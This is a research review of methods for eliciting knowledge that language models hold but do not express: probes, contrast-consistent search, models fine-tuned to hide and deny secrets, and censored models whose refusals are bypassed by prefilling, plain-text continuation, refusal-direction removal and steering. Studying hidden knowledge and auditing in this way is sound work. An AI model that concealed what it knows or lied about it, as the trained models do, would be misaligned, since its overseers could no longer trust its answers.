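Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of unexpressed knowledge into a quantity. Take a factual question with a set of plausible answers, some correct and some incorrect, and a function S that gives each answer a score. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

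K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of pairs).

K is 1 when every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and averages about 0.5 when the scores are random. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording.

A scoring function is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function achieves a higher average K than every external function:

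average K (internal) > highest average K (external) + Δ,

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

Gekhman and colleagues applied this to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and used a language model to grade them all. Their external scores were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

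One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's scores for six candidates were:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
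| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probe ranks all eight correctly, yet it scores both correct answers below 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 would reject them. Since K depends only on ranking, a badly placed cut-off like the one in Qwen3-0.6B cannot create a gap between the internal and external scores.

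For every model and type of question, the probe achieved a higher average K than any external score. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. Llama's gap was small largely because asking it to judge an answer worked well. This agrees with Villuri and colleagues' finding that the output probabilities can contain most of what a probe finds, though how much they contain varies between models.

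For 56% of the questions, the model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 samples. After the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate in 9% of all questions. This fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the answer a probability below 1%. The model might still write these answers with more samples, since an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

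Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy modestly. On average, the three smaller models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they took the most likely token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe's highest-scoring sample was used instead. If the correct answer had always been among the samples, the probe's choice would have been right 32.0% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so their method is not unsupervised. They used different people and things in the training and test questions, which prevented the probe from learning the facts itself. Their measure does not identify the cause of the gap. A rare fact may be hard for a model to produce even if training never discouraged it. A researcher would also need to show that training had made the answer less likely before calling it suppressed.

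### Facts that reinforcement learning recovers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found behavioural evidence for unexpressed facts without using a probe. They drew 128 answers to each factual question from Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and telling them not to write out reasoning. To prevent the training from teaching the tested facts, they removed test questions about facts covered in the training questions.

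When a model had answered a Natural Questions test item incorrectly and none of its 128 samples was correct, its top answer after training was correct 6 to 13% of the time. The rate was about 52% when 9 to 16 of the samples had been correct. Across all models and datasets, accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to its starting point. DPO hardly helped. On Natural Questions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 30.2% to 30.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.4%.

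The researchers conclude that training mainly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce. One or two samples from a trained model were often as likely to include the correct answer as 16 or 32 from the original. The difference narrowed with more samples, and with 256 the original could usually produce the same facts. Some of the recovered answers may still be better guesses, because rewarding correct answers can also teach a model which kinds of answer tend to be right.

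The result does show that zero correct samples out of 128 is weak evidence that a fact is missing. An answer with a 1% probability per sample is absent from all 128 about 28% of the time. The questions with no correct samples were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. The exception was the SimpleQA benchmark, where the models started at about 4 or 5% and barely improved. Like Gekhman and colleagues' probe, this method needs known answers, since the reward depends on them.

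### Recall or truth

A probe that separates correct from incorrect answers may be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. For example, a model may wrongly say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together in text, and the same kind of association gives it true facts about him. When asked where an obscure person was born, the model has no such association and may name almost any city.

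To separate these two types of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

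A probe on the final token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.69 for associated errors. For Mistral-7B, the AUCs were 0.92 and 0.63. Training the model to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer also worked better for unassociated errors. Llama refused 82% of new questions of that type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% of new associated-error questions after training on associated errors.

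This is a serious problem for anyone looking for suppressed truths, because popular misconceptions are likely to be associated errors. A probe could do well on a broad set of mistakes and still fail on these misconceptions. However, the test was hard because the researchers had selected associated errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. An AUC of 0.69 is also still above chance.

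Gekhman and colleagues' measure avoids part of the problem because it compares answers to the same question. All candidate answers to the Volvo question share a subject, so a signal that the model recognises that subject cannot rank them. The ranking could still reflect how strongly the model associates the subject with each candidate.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model such as Llama would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or a different one as it read the question. Overall, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on either model could predict the other's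 success.

On the questions where the two models differed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. This advantage appeared in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but not in mathematics. On factual questions, the probes must therefore have detected something beyond how hard a question is for models in general.

This only partly answers Cheang and colleagues, who believe the activations represent whether retrieval is under way. The advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which Ashuach and colleagues think reflects each model retrieving its own memories. A convincing truth probe would have to work on questions where a strong association leads to the wrong answer.

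### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving a model something specific to hide. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never says it. The word does not appear in the prompts or the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to imitate.

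The researchers tried two ways of finding the word in the activations. The logit lens applies the output layer to activations from a middle layer, to see which tokens they favour. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. They counted a method as successful if it found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

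Asking for the word directly never worked, and prompts designed to trick the model revealed 17.5% of the words. Making the model continue a reply whose opening was already written revealed 15% before the game started and 70% after three rounds. A second language model that read only the hints guessed 95%. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder each found 35% with one guess per attempt. With five guesses, the logit lens found 75% and the sparse autoencoder found 55%.

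Reading the text was therefore more effective than reading the activations, even when the activation methods had five times as many guesses. The activation methods also benefited from the researchers' choice of layer 32, which they picked because it often revealed the secret. Choosing a layer this way requires knowing some secrets in advance.

In a follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added two other kinds of secret. For the user-gender model, they trained Gemma 2 9B on 500 personal questions with answers that always assumed the user was a woman, or always a man. The model also learned to deny knowing the user's gender. The other model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions written in Base64, a standard text encoding, and would not reveal them.

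The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. They asked the Taboo model to give hints about a word of its choice, and tested the user-gender model on questions where the right choice depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt. This is behavioural evidence that the models used their secrets, but it does not show which activations were responsible.

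Next, a small language model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret. It generally did better when given information from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, collected while the secret-keeping models answered ordinary prompts. The same information from the original models mostly did not help, so the signal usually came from the secret-keeping training. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode.

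With direct questions about the secret, by contrast, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user-gender and encoded-instruction models when it could supply the beginning of a turn for the model to complete. Activation methods also did better than reading the reply alone, but by a smaller margin. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo model. The researchers point out that a model can refuse a question without retrieving its secret, so on many refusals the activations may contain no trace of it. A better time to examine the activations is when the model needs the secret to answer.

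In an earlier draft of the follow-up, the training data for the Taboo and user-gender models contained no unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards their secrets, which made activation methods look unrealistically good on Taboo. The final version corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

Ordinary chat made up a much smaller share of Bersia and Gaintseva's training data, at most half, which may explain why a trace of the secret remained when their models handled unrelated requests. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, named the secret from 93% of the hints given by their more cooperative models. That rate may be high partly because of how those models were trained.

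### Models censored by their developers

Some models already withhold information, so researchers don't have to train them to do it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese open models that often refuse questions or make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must contain at least some of the information.

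The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 for tuning the methods and 90 for testing. To establish the facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model.

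They tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, sampling ten replies to each question. The table gives the percentage of facts that the replies stated correctly more often than they contradicted, and the percentage that they contradicted more often. The replies never mentioned the remaining facts.

| Method | 32B: stated | 32B: contradicted | 8B: stated | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
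| Ordinary questions | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| General instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Having the model continue the user's turn | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Continuing plain text without the chat format | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Sixteen truthful answers as examples | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
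| Fine-tuning on general honesty data | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Removing a refusal direction from the weights | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |

One ordinary reply from the larger model mentioned 44.9% of the facts on average, and ten sampled replies together mentioned 68.8%. Steering raised the figure to 84.9%, but two text-only methods did slightly better. On the smaller model, steering did much worse than both, and fine-tuning on honesty was the most effective. None of the fine-tuning data concerned the censored topics, so the recovered facts must have come from the model.

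The steering vector also used supervision. Casademunt and colleagues built it from activations under instructions to be truthful or deceptive, then used the ten development questions to choose the layer and strength. They also tried a sparse autoencoder but found no evidence that it worked, because most of its features only reflected the words in the text.

Prompting also worked on much larger models. The researchers scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness. Having the models continue plain text without the chat format raised the average score from 15 to 83 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from 27 to 76 for Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers did not test steering on these models because of their size.

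Some methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship, without needing to encourage honesty. Examples of unrelated conversations made replies more truthful, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. These methods are useful for recovering facts, but their success does not show where the model represents truth.

The study also tested whether researchers could detect false replies. In the simplest method, the censored model judged the accuracy of its own reply, which was presented as another model's work. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on truthful and untruthful replies, was 86.3% for the 32B model and 83.2% for the 8B model. The uncensored GPT-4.1 mini reached 91.8% and 96.3%. Asking the models directly whether they had said anything inaccurate was less reliable, at 75.3% and 34.4%.

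For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe on 306 contrast pairs. Each pair contained the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The probe scored 71.3% on the 32B model and 82.7% on the 8B model. The lower score on the larger model may be partly due to the cut-off, which the researchers set using ordinary chat data. At that cut-off, the probe flagged 85.7% of untruthful replies but also 43.0% of truthful ones.

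These results show how suppressed information can differ from hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it. The Qwen models often denied facts that they could identify as true when asked in another way. An external score based on those judgements would capture much of this knowledge, so a probe might add little.

### Trained secrets or natural censorship

The main advantage of training a secret into a model is that the researcher knows the right answer and can check that the model uses it, so a wrong guess clearly counts against the elicitation method. The disadvantage is that a small, recent piece of fine-tuning may leave unusually strong traces. The early Taboo results show how large this effect can be. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data reduces it, but the secret is still artificial.

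The training also differs. The Taboo and user-gender models learned their secrets and learned to conceal them in the same supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning usually works on information the model learned much earlier, and Li and colleagues found that supervised and reinforcement training can have quite different effects on how a network uses information. A method's success on a trained secret is therefore weak evidence about what it will find after RLHF or DPO.

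Censored models are more realistic in this respect, but their hidden content is less certain. GPT-4.1 mini's output may include a fact that Qwen never learned, and no elicitation method could recover it. The researchers also chose the questions by how badly Qwen3-32B answered them, and their scoring favoured false answers over refusals. The percentages would therefore be different for another set of questions.

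One remedy is to score a method only on facts that the censored model has stated correctly at least once. This gives more confidence that the information is present, although a few correct statements may be lucky guesses. It also limits the test to facts that prompting or sampling can reach, so it is harder for an activation method to show any advantage. A sensible order is to develop a method on trained secrets with plenty of unrelated training data, then test it on censored models without changing the settings.

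Neither type of model is a good test of hidden reasoning. The Taboo model has to use its word to produce a hint, and the user-gender model has to use one fact to adjust its advice, but neither task requires a chain of intermediate results. The censored questions mainly test recall. The encoded-instruction model comes closest to testing hidden reasoning, because it has to decode a message before following it. But the auditor only had to guess the message, and a correct guess does not show how the model decoded it or whether it did so in steps. A model used to test hidden reasoning needs an intermediate value that the experimenter can calculate, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and that would predictably change the answer if it were different.

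## Finding a direction from consistency alone

Most of the probes described so far learned from labelled answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead uses the logical rule that a claim and its denial cannot both be true, so a probe that measures truth should give them probabilities that add up to one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method as a way to learn what a model has worked out when its output can't be trusted.

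### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher first turns a set of yes-or-no questions into contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs the model on both texts in each pair and records the activation at the last token of each, written h⁺ for the yes version and h⁻ for the no version.

The two activations differ in at least two ways, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The first difference is usually much larger, so the researcher removes it by subtracting the mean yes activation from each h⁺ and the mean no activation from each h⁻. The two groups then have the same mean, and a probe can't separate them just by detecting the last word.

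Next comes a linear probe with a sigmoid, which turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term measures confidence. It is zero only if the probe gives one of the two texts a probability of zero.

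| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A confident and nearly consistent pair of answers has a fifth of the loss of an uninformative pair. The third row shows a small flaw in the loss. Answering 0.4 to everything is no more informative than answering 0.5, but its loss is lower because the confidence term only rewards probabilities near zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in that term, which changes the loss in the first row to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

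To answer a question, the trained probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means "yes" if high values stand for truth. But the loss doesn't determine whether they do. Reversing the sign of the weights and the constant turns every p into 1 − p, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses every answer but leaves the corrected loss at 0.02.

### The original results

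Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, inference and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the cut-off so that each answer came up half the time. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The fair comparison is with 67.2%, since the datasets were balanced and CCS also benefits from balance. The four-point gain varied by model, and CCS improved on T5's own answers by almost 13 points but did two points worse than RoBERTa's.

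In one experiment directly relevant to suppressed information, the prompt began with a series of absurd answers, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Using activations from the part of the network that reads the input, CCS scored 82.1% without the absurd answers and 83.8% with them. Using activations from the part that writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the output did. The earlier activations therefore kept information that had become harder to recover closer to the output.

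It is less clear that the model had begun to imitate falsehoods, because Burns and colleagues found that correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The unusual format may have caused the drop instead. They did not test models trained to deceive. They also point out that the method needs a model that evaluates whether its input is true, and that nobody knows exactly when models do this.

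### Principal components and eigenvalues

A simpler variant doesn't use the loss. After subtracting the group means, the researcher takes the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for each pair and finds the first principal component of these differences. Pairs on one side of zero along this component count as "yes" and the rest as "no". Taking differences within pairs cancels whatever the two texts share, such as the topic of the question. This differs from taking the first component of the pooled activations, as in Im and Li's comparison of steering methods. The variant scored 70.1% in the 2022 experiments, about one percentage point below CCS.

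*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested how much each of the two terms in the CCS loss contributes by training probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of them. On five datasets where CCS worked well, with accuracies of 87 to 100%, the confidence term alone gave 81 to 100% and the consistency term alone gave 60 to 70%. The consistency term may therefore contribute little. It still did poorly alone when Schouten and Bloem ruled out uninformative solutions by other means, such as fixing the length of the weight vector, so the confidence term must do more than prevent the probe from answering 0.5.

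Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can end up with a direction along which the activations barely vary. Every activation then gives a value near zero and every probability is near 0.5, so the pairs are trivially consistent. Consistency therefore has to be judged by how closely the two halves of a pair cancel relative to how much they vary.

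This can be written as a search for the direction v, of length one, that minimises

Σ (v·h⁺)(v·h⁻),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The sum is strongly negative when the two halves have large values of opposite sign. Four imaginary directions and two pairs show how this differs from the principal component:

| Direction | First pair (yes, no) | Second pair (yes, no) | Sum of squared differences | Sum of products |
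|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear contrast | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 32 | −8 |
| Faint contrast | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Shared topic | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 0 | 18 |
| Variation in one half only | 5, 0 | −5, 0 | 50 | 0 |

The principal component maximises the squared differences, so it selects the last direction, where the two halves don't oppose each other at all. The sum of products selects the clear contrast. The consistency term alone gives the clear and faint contrasts the same score, because the two halves cancel perfectly in both.

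The best v is an eigenvector of a matrix built from products of the yes and no activations, meaning a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Computing it requires no random starting point. This is an advantage over CCS, which can give very different probes from one run to the next. On one inference dataset, the accuracy of 30 CCS runs ranged from 49% to 90%, while the eigenvector scored 82%.

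The method also did much better than the first principal component when the researchers read the activations at the full stop after the answer. For statements about which country a city is in, the first principal component scored 51% and the eigenvector 99%. The information was in the second principal component, which scored 97%.

The eigenvalues show how many separate contrasts a dataset contains. If one is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main respect. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two stood out. The first direction was no better than chance at finding the plausible answer. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious. The second direction chose the plausible answer 70%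 of the time. Its high eigenvalue was a reason to examine it, but labels were needed to confirm that it tracked plausibility.

### Why consistency does not identify truth

The COPA result is one case of a general problem. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let g be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. The two values always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe's answer to each question is then g.

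Suppose a film review is negative, but the prompt mentions that a character called Alice thinks it is positive. A probe for agreement with Alice gives 1 to the version ending in "positive" and 0 to the version ending in "negative". A probe for the truth gives the opposite values, and both probes have zero loss.

A second proof covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of desired answers, another probe has the same loss and gives those answers. It replaces p with 1 − p on each question where the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the corrected loss is 0.02 before and after.

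These proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a real model's activations or that training would find them. To test whether training finds such probes in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts of three models and trained 50 probes from different random starting points in each setting. The largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

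In the first experiment, they randomly ended half of the film-review prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. The principal component separated the prompts by their last word, and so did many of the CCS probes. Both prompts in a pair end in the same word, so a linear probe can only succeed here if the activations encode the combination of that word with the proposed answer, as Chinchilla's evidently did.

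The researchers then replaced the random words with Alice's opinion, again assigned at random, and a statement that everyone agrees with her. The unsupervised probes predicted the opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" was the same in both places, so this result doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes.

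A third experiment avoids that explanation. Alice classified texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give about a company, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The principal component still tended to give the right answer. This result is weaker evidence of a general failure than those of the first two experiments, but it is closer to the real concern because the model had to infer Alice's opinion.

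Even an innocuous change to the prompt affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla's activations did better after an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths. Without labels, a researcher has no obvious way to know which wording is best.

One possible remedy is to remove distracting differences before training. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the means removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the last word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Its method groups pairs with similar activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If one cluster contained the "Banana" prompts and the other the "Shed" prompts, this would remove the difference between them. It could also remove information about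 truth if the clusters happened to match which answers are true.

Another response is to add more rules of logic. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may obey the same rules. Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the views of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, though neither side has counted them. Even with a short list, people would still have to distinguish the model's own knowledge from the human simulator, whose answers can be as consistent as the truth.

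### Three challenges on more realistic data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests whether the problem also arises in data not designed around the word "Banana". It argues that earlier tests made these methods look better than they are because truth was the most prominent feature in the data, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer.

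The researchers used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, before any post-training. Besides CCS and the principal component, they tested bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels some examples, those labelled examples go into its next prompt, and the process repeats. They also trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder questions. To see what was achievable, they trained probes on true labels and prompted the models with correctly labelled examples.

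**Prominent features other than truth.** The first test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was which. The researchers then added a feature to one of the two solutions at random:

- When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
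- When one solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

The professor's opinion probably did the most damage because it was the most prominent of the three in the activations, though the study did not measure prominence separately.

On political statements, almost every method followed political leaning instead of factual correctness. The exception was combinations of many principal components, which agreed more with the facts. On a third dataset, of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. The labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

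**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for rare misconduct by an AI system will have mostly harmless examples, which should make the truth direction harder to find. Suppose the activation along this direction is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If half of the claims are correct, the mean of the yes activations along this direction is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. If 90% are correct, the mean is 0.8, so subtracting it moves the yes version of a correct claim from 1 to 0.2 and that of an incorrect claim from −1 to −1.8. The variance is 0.36, compared with 1 in the balanced case, so truth is less prominent relative to other features. If all the claims are correct, subtracting the mean removes the signal completely.

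The same calculation applies when all the claims are incorrect. But when the researchers trained only on incorrect GSM8K solutions, CCS and the principal component did as well as they did on balanced data, or better. Training only on correct solutions made both considerably worse, as expected. The researchers don't explain the difference. Real activations may not take just two values, and if the model represents some mistakes more strongly than others, some variation along the truth direction would remain after the subtraction. The researchers also scored the probes by AUC, which measures how well they rank solutions, so the harm might have been greater for a user who needed each solution classified as correct or incorrect.

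The second test of imbalance used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences carried out an ordinary administrative task, and others also downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, and not on these sequences, had an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Even balanced training often gave poor results. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, attributes this to distracting features such as length.

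These figures may still be somewhat too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting that model's writing.

**Questions without an answer.** For the last challenge, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematical solutions and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this with

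relative confidence = ½·Var(G) / Var(all),

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores for mathematics and Var(all) is the variance of an equal mixture of both kinds. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same mean but the mathematical scores have a variance of 4 and the political ones a variance of 1, it is 2/2.5 = 80%. It also falls when a method gives the two kinds of question very different average scores. With both variances at 1 and the means 4 apart, it is 0.5/5 = 10%.

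Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with AUCs above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on relative confidence. CCS largely separated the mathematics from the politics, the most obvious contrast in the mixture, while bootstrapped prompting came to label all the politically liberal answers as correct.

That second failure is informative because bootstrapped prompting doesn't look for a direction. The technique comes from *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, in which Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues were trying to find out why a more elaborate method worked. That method, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. On several datasets,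 this was about as accurate as fine-tuning on true labels. But labels that mark every liberal answer as correct are also easy to predict from one another, so good results on ordinary benchmarks don't show that such a search will find the true labels. The three-challenges study did not test fine-tuning, so we don't know how this method would have done.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

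The researchers hoped that at least one of many candidate directions would be right, and that a few easy labels could help identify it. They combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either principal components or random directions. In one version, they gave each probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the combination so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This version uses no labels, but it tends to reinforce whatever the early probes have in common.

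The other version weighted each probe by its AUC on the number comparisons. The weights were proportional to exp((AUC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one at chance. The researchers also tried training a single probe with the CCS loss on the hard questions and true labels on the easy ones.

These methods helped in some cases, but none was reliable on all three challenges. Combining principal components avoided political leaning on the political statements but not toxicity on the news comments. Scaling the probes so that each contributed equally made the results worse on GSM8K with the professor's opinion. On the same data, the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* did not appreciably improve on ordinary mean subtraction.

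Easy labels are most useful when the model represents truth the same way on easy and hard questions. The good result on computer commands suggests that it sometimes does, at least in the larger model. But easy labels can't rule out the human simulator. Shrivastava and colleagues add that training on easy data works less well in practice when the hard data differ enough from it.

### Where labels enter through the sign

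All of these evaluations used labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy both ways on each test set and reported the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues did much the same, and the three-challenges study chose whichever end gave the higher AUC.

Choosing a probe's sign after seeing its test results has little effect on a useless probe if the test set is large. With 400 independent guesses, choosing the better sign raises the expected accuracy from 50% to about 52%. The effect is more serious for a probe that is systematically wrong, since an accuracy of 30% becomes 70%. Suppose the probe measures which answers people approve of, and the test consists of popular misconceptions, where the approved answer is usually false. The reversed probe would look like a truth detector on this test, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the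 approved answer is usually true.

Choosing the sign separately for each test set can also hide a failure to generalise. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of task often worked on others, and took this as evidence that the models had a general representation of truth. But a direction that meant "true" for film reviews and "false" for logic questions would also pass if the sign could change between datasets. A stricter test would use the same sign for every dataset.

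Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" should give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one. For example, if "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" land on opposite sides, the side where "Paris is in France and Paris is in Japan" lands should be the false side. They proposed this as possible in principle and did not use it in their evaluations. The method requires a model that represents compound statements well enough for the probe to classify them.

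This trick determines the sign of the direction but not which property the probe measures. If the direction represents what Alice believes, and Alice is logical, she will also reject the statement about France and Japan, so the conjunction will show which end means "Alice believes this".

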